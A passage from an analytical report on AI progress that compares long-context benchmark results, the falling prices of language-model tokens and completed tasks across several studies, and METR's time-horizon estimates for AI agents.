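Anthropic's system cards for its next Opus models do not show whether it reversed the drop. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, from May, includes only one long-context test, GraphWalks. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, includes only ProgramBench in its long-context section, though the May card had listed it as a coding test. Within six months, Anthropic had removed first MRCR and then GraphWalks from that section.

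### Is there a trend to extrapolate?

Models got better at using long inputs. On the eight-passage version of MRCR, the leading model of June 2025 scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% on inputs of at least 128,000 tokens and close to 80% on inputs of more than half a million. The longest input on which the best model could score 80% grew at least 16-fold in eight months, and perhaps nearly a hundredfold. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI corrected the test in December 2025.

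That is too little to support a yearly rate for the next decade, because it rests on two models, and the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, fell back below 80 at both lengths. A trend line through only the record scores would leave out Opus 4.7, which didn't set a record, but a customer who switched to it from Opus 4.6 would have noticed the drop.

The rapid gain before the drop also counts against the view that models cannot get much better at this. Lee argued in November 2025 that the problem comes from the attention mechanism, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. He expected engineering to reduce the problem but not solve it, and complex work lasting days or weeks to suffer most. Three months later, Opus 4.6 had overcome much of the problem, at least in retrieving passages. Lee's concern holds up better for reasoning in several steps. On the harder GraphWalks task, the same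 model's score fell by a third between 256,000 tokens and a million, though the larger network in the longer input accounts for some of that loss.

There is hardly any evidence above a million tokens to extrapolate from, because the longest MRCR and GraphWalks problems are about that long. Mirendil's full results for Fern, still unpublished in October 2026, could begin to fill that gap.

Some agents already work through far more text than their models can use at once. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. It used compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, at every 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of the model's window. The model could use up to ten million tokens in total. Raising this limit from one million to ten million considerably improved accuracy on very hard questions, but the older Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from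 a higher limit. For agents that work this way, accuracy at 50,000 tokens and the quality of the summaries may matter more than accuracy at a million.

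## Records of posted token prices

Agents that read millions of tokens to find one answer are practical only if those tokens are cheap. Published estimates of how quickly token prices fall range from 40% a year to a factor of 900 a year, even though the researchers worked from similar public price lists. Over ten years, a 40% yearly fall would make a price about 165 times lower, while a tenfold yearly fall would make it ten billion times lower.

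The estimates cover different years and models. They also differ in how they hold quality constant, which matters because developers keep selling better models at similar prices.

### The cheapest model that passes a test

One way to hold quality constant is to pick a test score and follow the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, did this for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 scored at least 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B reached that score for $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about twelvefold a year. Appenzeller warned that the rate might slow, because it was unclear how much more some of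 the causes could lower prices.

In 2025 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI extended the method to six tests and many score levels. For each level they kept every model that was cheaper than all earlier models at that level, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price. They averaged input and output prices, giving input three times the weight of output. They left out reasoning models, whose many hidden tokens make prices per token misleading. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50. When they dropped the data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200.

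No price in these data fell 900-fold in a year. The fitted line closest to that rate tracks the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and it runs through only four models over seven months. GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet $6 in June, Gemini 1.5 Pro $2.19 in September and Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, $0.12 in December. The price fell about 62-fold in total, mostly because of Phi 4. Phi 4 scored 53%, exactly the score needed for inclusion, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own results on this test at about three points, so chance alone could have kept Phi 4 off the line.

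Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist, which later prices can test. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) lists the prices of 318 models, collected in March 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models. At the median rate of 50-fold a year, Phi 4's price of $0.12 per million tokens would have fallen to less than a tenth of a cent by then. Even at the slowest rate, ninefold a year, the $0.07 that Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B cost in October 2024 would have fallen to about a quarter of a cent. The cheapest model on the list, regardless of quality, cost one cent.

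### Prices by tier

Du also fitted exponential trends to 60 dated list prices from 2020 to 2026, split into three tiers by input price: economy (below $0.50 per million tokens), mid ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (above $5). The fitted halving times were 1.10 years for economy prices (R² = 0.19), 1.55 years for mid-tier prices (R² = 0.31) and 3.59 years for the 12 flagship prices (R² = 0.031). The fit is loose in all three tiers, and release date explains almost none of the variation in flagship prices.

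These rates are a poor measure of price at constant quality. The fit does not account for models improving, and sorting models into tiers by price hides part of any fall, since a flagship that drops below $5 leaves its tier. The sorting is also inconsistent. Du illustrates the mid tier with GPT-4 at $30, GPT-4 Turbo at $10, GPT-4o at $5 and GPT-4.1 at $2, although the first two cost far more than the tier's limit.

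The finding on flagships is still useful because developers charge more for some new models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens, about 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens.

Du dates a break in the overall trend to May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered a model at $0.14. Du interprets the break as the point when competition began to drive prices down. The test for the break gives a p-value of 0.005, but Du tried many dates and kept the one with the strongest result, which makes an ordinary p-value too low.

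### Matched models and hedonic indices

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures software prices by comparing the same products from month to month. Applied to AI, this method gives a matched-model index, which tracks each model's posted price and includes a new model only from its second month on sale. The index misses most of the change in this market because developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality, so it records a price cut when a better model is released at the same price.

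Suppose that models A, B and C have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 points, and that across the market one extra point doubles the price at any date. A is available in month 1, B joins in month 2 and C in month 3, all at $10. In month 4 all three prices drop to $9.

| Month | Models on sale | Price of each | Average capability | Matched-model index | Hedonic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
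| 2 | A, B | $10 | 1.5 | 100 | 71 |
| 3 | A, B, C | $10 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | A, B, C | $9 | 2 | 90 | 45 |

In month 2 average capability rises by half a point, which the market values at a factor of √2, so the hedonic index drops from 100 to 71. The same happens in month 3. Both indices reflect the price cut in month 4. The cheapest-model method, applied at A's level, would also show no fall before month 4, because until then no model as good as A costs less than $10.

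The hedonic result depends heavily on how much an extra point of capability raises the price. If an extra point raised it by only 41%, the index would be 71 in month 3 instead of 50.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built both kinds of index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, most of them recovered from archived web pages. The first step was to place models on a single capability scale, using 4,605 scores on 64 tests. For model m with score s on test k, the scale assumes

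ln(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error

where θ is the model's capability, d the test's difficulty and a how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu then regressed prices on capability:

ln(price) = α + β × θ + δ + error

Here β is the value of capability, and δ, a separate term for each month, traces how the price of a given capability changes. Zhu re-estimated the regression over moving 13-month windows so that β could change with the market.

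From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89). The matched-model index fell by 7% a year (0.07). The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the hedonic index fell entirely because the models got better.

The 0.51 figure is conservative. Capability scores are uncertain, so Zhu decided in advance to replace each one with twenty random draws from its plausible range. The added noise weakens the measured link between capability and price, which lowers β. Using the original scores gives 0.89 a year and a third method gives 0.75, and Zhu does not know which of the three figures is right.

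The fall was also very uneven. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 contributed the most in February, and OpenAI's small models GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini accounted for most of the movement in September. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Its net change over those months was +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. Starting the calculation one month later, in February 2025, lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Zhu therefore says the rate does not support a forecast.

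### How much of the disagreement comes from the method

The choice of a hedonic index accounts for only part of the gap between 40% a year and tenfold a year. Zhu also followed the cheapest model above a fixed capability in the same data, as the older studies did. The lowest price fell by 37% a year (1.6-fold) among models above the January 2025 median, and by 57% (2.3-fold) above the 75th percentile, though the second figure is very uncertain. Both rates are far below Appenzeller's tenfold, even though the number of models above the median grew from 14 to 268, which should have made low prices easier to find. Prices per token at a given quality therefore probably fell more slowly after the start of 2025.

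The OECD publishes a quality-adjusted price index. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, reported an average fall of 80% in two years. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) gives a fall of nearly 80% for language models between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 50% a year. Both are much closer to Zhu's rate than to the older ones, even though the first covers 2023 and 2024, when the prices of the cheapest models were falling fastest. This is possible because the average price across the market can fall much more slowly than the lowest price.

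| Source | What the price is for | Period | Yearly fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median | Cheapest model above a test score | 2021–2025 | 50-fold (98%) | 2 months |
| Appenzeller | Cheapest model above a test score | 2021–2024 | 10-fold (90%) | 4 months |
| Zhu | Cheapest model above the 75th percentile | 2025–July 2026 | 57% | 10 months |
| OECD | Language models, adjusted for quality | 2024–April 2026 | About 50% | 12 months |
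| Du | Economy models, no quality adjustment | 2022–March 2026 | 47% | 13 months |
| Zhu | All models, hedonic index | 2025–July 2026 | 40% | 16 months |
| Zhu | Existing models only | 2025–July 2026 | 7% | 10 years |

Active buyers may have done better than the averages suggest, because Zhu's index gives unused and popular models the same weight. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter in 2025, a simpler hedonic index fell about sevenfold a year (1.94 in natural logarithms). When the models were weighted by the tokens customers sent them, the index fell more than twentyfold a year (3.07). These figures cover one marketplace in one year, which includes both of the big drops, but they show that customers who switch to good new models can see prices fall at something like the older rates.

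### Contaminated tests

All the quality adjustments rely on test scores, which can be too high if a model's training data included the questions. This directly affects the cheapest-model method, because a small, cheap model with an inflated score can pass a threshold it would otherwise miss. Epoch AI noted that developers seemed to use knowledge of the tests in training more often from 2024 on. The fastest price trends also begin after January 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from inflated scores.

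Zhu looked for contamination in the ten tests that connect older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Nine allowed a comparison between models released in different years, and on six of those, models of equal ability scored differently depending on their release year. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between generations of models.

Removing the six suspect tests hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation between the old and new scales was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them, which the hedonic index uses. With capability estimates taken at face value, the price of one standard deviation of capability fell by about half, and the yearly decline shrank from 0.89 to 0.38. With the cautious treatment, the yearly decline shrank from 0.51 to 0.34, and the interval then included zero. As in the example with three models,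 the improvement in capability was about as large as before, but it appeared to affect prices less.

The removal shows that the size of the fall depends on which tests go into the scale. Across all combinations of tests and treatments, Zhu's estimates run from 0.34 to 0.89 a year, or annual falls of 29% to 59%. The removal does not prove that the lower rates are right, because it also discards information and the remaining tests may be contaminated too.

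### What list prices leave out

Posted prices exclude the discounts that many customers get, and some of these discounts are larger than the price changes above. With caching, the input for a 100-turn agent run can cost less than a tenth of the list price. A customer who started caching in 2025 could therefore have cut its input costs by more than the total fall in Zhu's index over 18 months. Large companies also negotiate private prices. If discounts became larger or more common, the prices customers paid fell faster than list prices, but no public record shows whether discounts changed in this way.

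Hidden reasoning tokens have the opposite effect. The OECD's *AIKoD data* adjusts for them by multiplying the output price by a coefficient, which it defines as visible output divided by total output. That ratio is less than one and would make reasoning models look cheaper, so the OECD presumably means the inverse. In OpenAI's sample request, 162 of 1,186 output tokens were visible. Applying the inverse ratio from that request would raise GPT-5's price from $3.44 to about $19 per million tokens, counting three parts input to one part output. What customers pay for finished work can therefore change at a different rate from posted token prices. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year.

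List prices may also be below cost, and could rise when the subsidies end. Xing (2026) says in *AI Token Futures Market* that providers sell below the cost of serving each request to win customers, and expects prices to become volatile after 2027. Xing gives no cost data for this claim, and proposes a financial contract that would be useful only if prices were volatile. Du, by contrast, concludes that OpenAI's price for its reasoning model o1 reflected market power rather than cost, because OpenAI charged $15 when DeepSeek sold R1 at $0.55. That follows only if DeepSeek was making money at $0.55. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explained the earlier price falls, though it did not model margins.

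### Prices since July 2026

Of the 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August 2026, 72% kept the same price, and the median change was zero. But an earlier version of the paper, which included August, reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year. Zhu had taken August's prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and almost all the listings changed with the source. Zhu dropped August from the November version, despite having set a rule against doing so before looking at that month's results. That was probably the right decision, given how little the same models' prices moved.

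By the end of 2026, posted prices had not all moved the same way. Subquadratic charged $0.10 per million input tokens for Savant in December, the same as Google charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Anthropic's price per token fell by 73% from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's flagship model had become more expensive by autumn 2026. On a three-to-one blend of input and output prices, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, GPT-4o $7.50 in May 2024 and GPT-5 $3.44 in August 2025. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale from GPT-4 through GPT-5 gives about $1.20 for autumn 2026, but OpenAI was then charging $20 for GPT-6 Astra. The line also leaves out GPT-4.5, which cost almost $94. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the progress on advanced tests has come from more expensive models.

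Astra costs nearly six times as much as GPT-5, but the price at constant quality could still have fallen if Astra is sufficiently more capable. Astra would have to be roughly three to four standard deviations more capable to account for the price difference, based on the relationship between price and capability that Zhu estimated for mid-2026. The average model on sale improved by about one and a half standard deviations in the 18 months to July 2026.

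## Studies of what a completed task costs

The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens used, so a task can cost more even as the price per token falls. In an illustration from Gundlach and colleagues, the price per token drops tenfold but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, so it costs ten times as much. As a real example, they cite a December 2024 run in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get a high score with o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

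Models that reason before they answer have increased token use, even on unchanged tests. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis published what it spent running reasoning models through its usual suite. Many startups and university groups could no longer afford to repeat those tests.

### The cost of a fixed test score

Gundlach and colleagues published their study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They took each model's lowest posted prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens, including reasoning tokens, each model used on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. The researchers multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running a model through each whole test once.

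They then fitted a regression for each test:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t + error

Here s is the model's score as a proportion and t is the date. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. The main version excludes every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a cost-conscious customer would have no reason to buy such a model.

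| Test | Data points, best-value models | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.68 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a five- to tenfold fall per year, well below the median 50-fold fall that Epoch AI found for token prices in 2025. They attribute the difference to counting tokens, leaving out the years before 2024, and having almost ten times as many models per test.

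Of the three tests, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to paid work, but it has the weakest evidence. The interval for its yearly change in cost runs from a factor of 0.68, which is a rise of almost half, to a 32-fold fall.

The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an earlier study by Erol and colleagues, measured the average cost of a correct answer, counting failed attempts. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the study found that this cost fell 24.5-fold per year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.2-fold per year on the 2024 AIME. Their own figure for the mock AIME is more than three times the 2024 AIME figure, although the problems are very similar. Erol and colleagues also found that common techniques for improving a model's performance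 at the time of use seldom made correct answers meaningfully cheaper.

### How much of the fall comes from better algorithms

A price can fall because computing gets cheaper, because models need less of it, or because sellers accept smaller margins, which can't shrink forever. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by studying open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it.

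Among the best-value open-weight models, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME. Gundlach and colleagues divided these rates by the fall in hardware costs, which they took to be 30% a year, or a factor of 1.43. That leaves about 3.2 and 3.3, which they attribute to algorithms. Dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open-weight ones gives a rough figure for competition, about 1.2 on GPQA and 2.5 on the AIME. For the AIME the parts multiply to the total:

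1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms) × 2.5 (competition) ≈ 11.7

The hardware figure may be slightly too high. It comes from an Epoch AI analysis whose title gives an improvement in performance per dollar of around 30% a year, which would be a factor of 1.3 and a cost reduction of 23%. With that correction, the factor attributed to algorithms rises only slightly, to about 3.6.

Here "algorithms" means everything left over after accounting for hardware and competition, including better training data, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and any inflated test scores. The figure of 3 is also uncertain. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used an earlier set of prices and a different test, open-weight prices fell by a factor of 3 to 4 a year in a regression and by a factor of about 12 when they grouped models by score. A reader objected that even the cheapest provider may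 charge extra for speed, so its price may be higher than the running cost. The researchers agreed, and said they hoped that using the lowest price for every model would limit the problem.

For a projection, the causes of the price decline matter more than its overall rate. If competition has already cut margins as far as it can, only hardware and algorithms can lower prices further, and the AIME rate drops from a factor of 11.7 a year to 4.7. Over ten years, prices would fall by a factor of nearly 50 billion at the higher rate and about 5 million at the lower one.

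### The plunging price of thought

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, they used five tests: the mock AIME, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and a set of puzzles about unfamiliar games. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. According to Zhu, they searched across different models, reasoning settings and token limits.

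The average fall was 47% per quarter. It was slower on games, at 39% to 43% per quarter (about 7- to 9-fold a year), and faster on mathematics, at 50% to 52% (16- to 19-fold a year). The average is faster than Gundlach and colleagues' range, but their interval for the AIME reaches 26-fold. Both studies use Epoch AI's test results, so they are not independent.

One of the report's examples shows how much a single pricing decision can affect cost. At the end of January 2025, an OpenAI model answered 81.25% of the GPQA questions correctly at an average of $0.30 per question. Pplware calls the model o3, but the date it gives, 31 January, is when the smaller o3-mini was released. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, reached the same score at $0.0004 per question. Pplware reports a 725-fold fall in cost, or about 80-fold a year.

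OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026 (Willison, 2026). That is one day short of 18 months after 31 January 2025, so the example very probably uses the reduced price. At the old price, the fall would have been 145-fold, or about 28-fold a year. OpenAI said the cut was partly due to its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had used to make the servers and the model's calculations more efficient. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 80% came from these efficiency gains and how much from a smaller profit margin.

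Latent Space pointed out that, after the same price cut, Luna matched GPT-5.4's score on the Artificial Analysis index at roughly one-thirteenth of the price per token. GPT-5.4 had been OpenAI's flagship about four months earlier. If the price of that score kept falling at the same rate for a year, it would fall about 2,000-fold. Latent Space advised its readers to discount the figure because developers train to some extent for public tests. The comparison also leaves out how many tokens each model needed.

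Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of achieving a given score falls by about 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates are equivalent to about 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. The slowdown is clear on three of the five tests. It may explain why Gundlach and colleagues saw such a fast decline in their highest band of scores, which models had reached most recently. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* relays the possible explanation that the first developer to reach a new capability can charge a premium until competitors catch up, though the report does not test this.

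This slowdown matters for extrapolation because the 13-fold average mixes new capabilities with others that are two years old. The price of a capability that is already cheap in 2026 will probably fall at closer to the slower rate, and nobody yet knows what happens after five years, let alone ten. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes prices falling by a factor of hundreds of thousands in half a decade, but it also notes that the measurements start in 2023 and that everything earlier is extrapolation.

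### Why Zhu's data do not settle the matter

Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed tasks, with a very different result. He multiplied each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then ran the same kind of hedonic regression he used for token prices. Depending on the version, the quality-adjusted price per task rose by 36% a year from April 2025, more than doubled from September 2025, or fell by 38% from March 2026. All the intervals include zero, and the first runs from a fall of 46% to more than a fourfold rise.

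A large part of the problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. His series therefore cannot show whether a model's token use changed between 2025 and summer 2026. An earlier version of the paper reported a per-task result, which Zhu has since withdrawn because the data do not establish it.

Zhu did not find a decline, but that is much weaker than finding that there was none. He also measures a different quantity. His index averages over the models on sale, while Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest way to reach a score. His per-task data cover just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost at some level of performance in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu says that his series cannot test their result.

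A 13-fold fall a year is 2.6 in natural logarithms. The largest fall within any of Zhu's intervals is 1.5, or about 4.6-fold a year. So unless the token counts are badly off, the typical model's price per task did not fall by close to 13-fold a year, even if the lowest price did.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of long reasoning

Studies of a fixed test score leave out customers who want a model to do something that no model could do last year. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, argues that these customers face a lasting burden.

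Ord's argument starts from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord thinks this improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but the longer outputs cost money every time anyone uses the model.

Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning on its own improves models little for the computing it uses. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. Using 100 times more computing when the model answers questions raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The training curve is roughly half as steep, so matching the larger gain would take about 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training.

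He then used METR's data on timed tasks to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its most economical and $13 near the limit of what it could do, where more spending hardly helped. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, more than a human would have charged.

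GPT-5 cost about $10 per attempt at the 45-minute task and $240 per attempt at the two-hour one. The longer task takes less than three times as long but costs about 25 times as much. Resending the growing history at each step explains only part of this increase, because a cost that grew with the square of the length would have risen sevenfold. The agent also fails these tasks half the time. Including retries, a successful run by o3 at its limit would cost about $1,050 on average.

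Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first customers will pay heavily for them, but he disputes that the burden lasts. Ord's cost analysis included only models that were at the frontier when they came out, so it could not show how quickly the same work becomes cheaper afterwards.

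Denain's main example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million to do the same. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, the bottom of the fivefold to tenfold range that Denain gives for the overall trend.

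He attributes this to several improvements working together. Developers distil large models into small ones and train models to reason more concisely, and each generation of chips does more calculation per dollar. He also doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts have no numbers on the computing axis and Ord had few data points. Newer training methods may do much better, in which case future models could improve with less help from long outputs.

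Denain also notes weaknesses in his own argument. Below some size, a model is probably too small to work well as a general agent, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they tend to do especially well on the benchmarks researchers use to calculate the price falls. Prices for real work may therefore be falling more slowly than the measured trend. This seems the weakest point in the case for persistent falls, since nearly all the evidence for them comes from short questions with known answers.

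Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes a different part of Ord's case. It attributes the higher costs to models completing longer tasks, and estimates that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the cost of a human. According to Redwood, that share has not increased as models have improved.

That is far from Ord's $350 an hour. Part of the gap may come from the choice of models, and part from the point on the spending curve at which cost is measured. Ord's figure for Grok 4 is more than 30 times as high at its limit as at its most economical point. An agent may be good value on most of the tasks it can do but still too expensive on the hardest ones.

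### What different buyers can expect

Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the same data, the cost of a fixed score fell while the cost of the best available score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The rising trend is based on only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests, so the exact rates are not very reliable. The upward direction is easier to believe because reasoning models use many more tokens.

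A firm that needs the same job done every year, such as sorting incoming invoices, benefits from the falling cost mainly by finding and switching to cheaper models. If it keeps its original model, it will save very little. It has to test the cheaper models on its own invoices, because a small model may score well on benchmarks and still do worse on the actual job.

A laboratory searching for a new proof, or a security team looking for a flaw that others have missed, may always want the best model available. Their bill goes up, although they get more for the money, so they should not budget as if AI becomes ten times cheaper each year.

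Results on a fixed budget improve each year, but more slowly than record scores suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, progress among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast. The budget mattered much less on the mock AIME, where a model costing $0.10 matched a given score about three months after one costing $1 had reached it.

The remaining case is a buyer waiting for a new capability to become affordable. If it costs C at first, is worth B to the buyer, and becomes cheaper by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

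ln(C / B) / ln g

Denain imagines that when an AI can first build a faithful copy of a complicated economic model's web interface, the job costs $50,000. A buyer who values the copy at $500 would have to wait two years if the cost falls tenfold a year, and just under three if it falls fivefold. If it falls 1.7-fold a year, the rate in Gundlach and colleagues' lowest band, the buyer would wait almost nine years.

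## Timed-task evaluations of AI agents

A lower cost per task helps a buyer only if an agent can finish the task. METR, the evaluation organisation behind the time-horizon study, gives the same software tasks to agents and skilled people to measure the length of the tasks agents can finish. Its estimates have grown faster than its researchers projected in 2025, but they have also become much less certain because by early 2026 the best agents could do most of METR's tasks.

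### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks that a computer can score. The shortest are single decisions, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades so that it runs 30 times as fast.

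METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. When METR has no usable timing for a task, its researchers estimate the length.

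Each agent then attempts every task about six to eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, h the 50% time horizon and β the steepness of the fall. The fit picks the h and β that make the observed results most likely. Many tasks belong to families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and each task counts for less the larger its family is. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

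horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put these lengths at 3 hours 6 minutes for 80% and at least 16 hours for 50%. If h is exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.85. The curve then gives a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task and 32% on a 40-hour task, although METR had no tasks that long when it tested the model.

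METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's 50% success rate by task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon on the original tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

METR counts only coherent work as a long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Searching ten million words for one sentence could be divided up in the same way, so a model could have a very long context window and still have a short time horizon.

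### Horizons before and after the March 2026 correction

METR has made two changes that affect its whole series of estimates. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on steep curves that made every curve a little too flat. The mistake had raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

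The table lists the two calculations separately. The earlier figures come from METR's (2026) announcement of version 1.1. The later figures for Opus 4.5 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Before |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes | Before |
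| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10 hours | After |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | After |
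| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | After |

Opus 4.5 has a third published value, 4 hours 49 minutes, from the original set of tasks. The three values are for the same model and differ by much less than the width of any of their intervals, but a chart that mixes them will still show small rises and falls that don't reflect progress.

The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. METR's corrected figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50% horizon. For the models in the 2025 study, the ratio was roughly a fifth. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, more than two and a half times that of Opus 4.6.

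The 80% figure for Mythos Preview has the advantage that METR has plenty of tasks around three hours long and very few around sixteen. But it comes from the same curve as the 50% figure, and that curve has only two adjustable parameters, according to a METR note by one of the study's main authors. An agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent improves on very long tasks, even if it does as well as before on tasks near that horizon. METR would need many more tasks to estimate a 99% horizon.

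### How the start date changes the forecast

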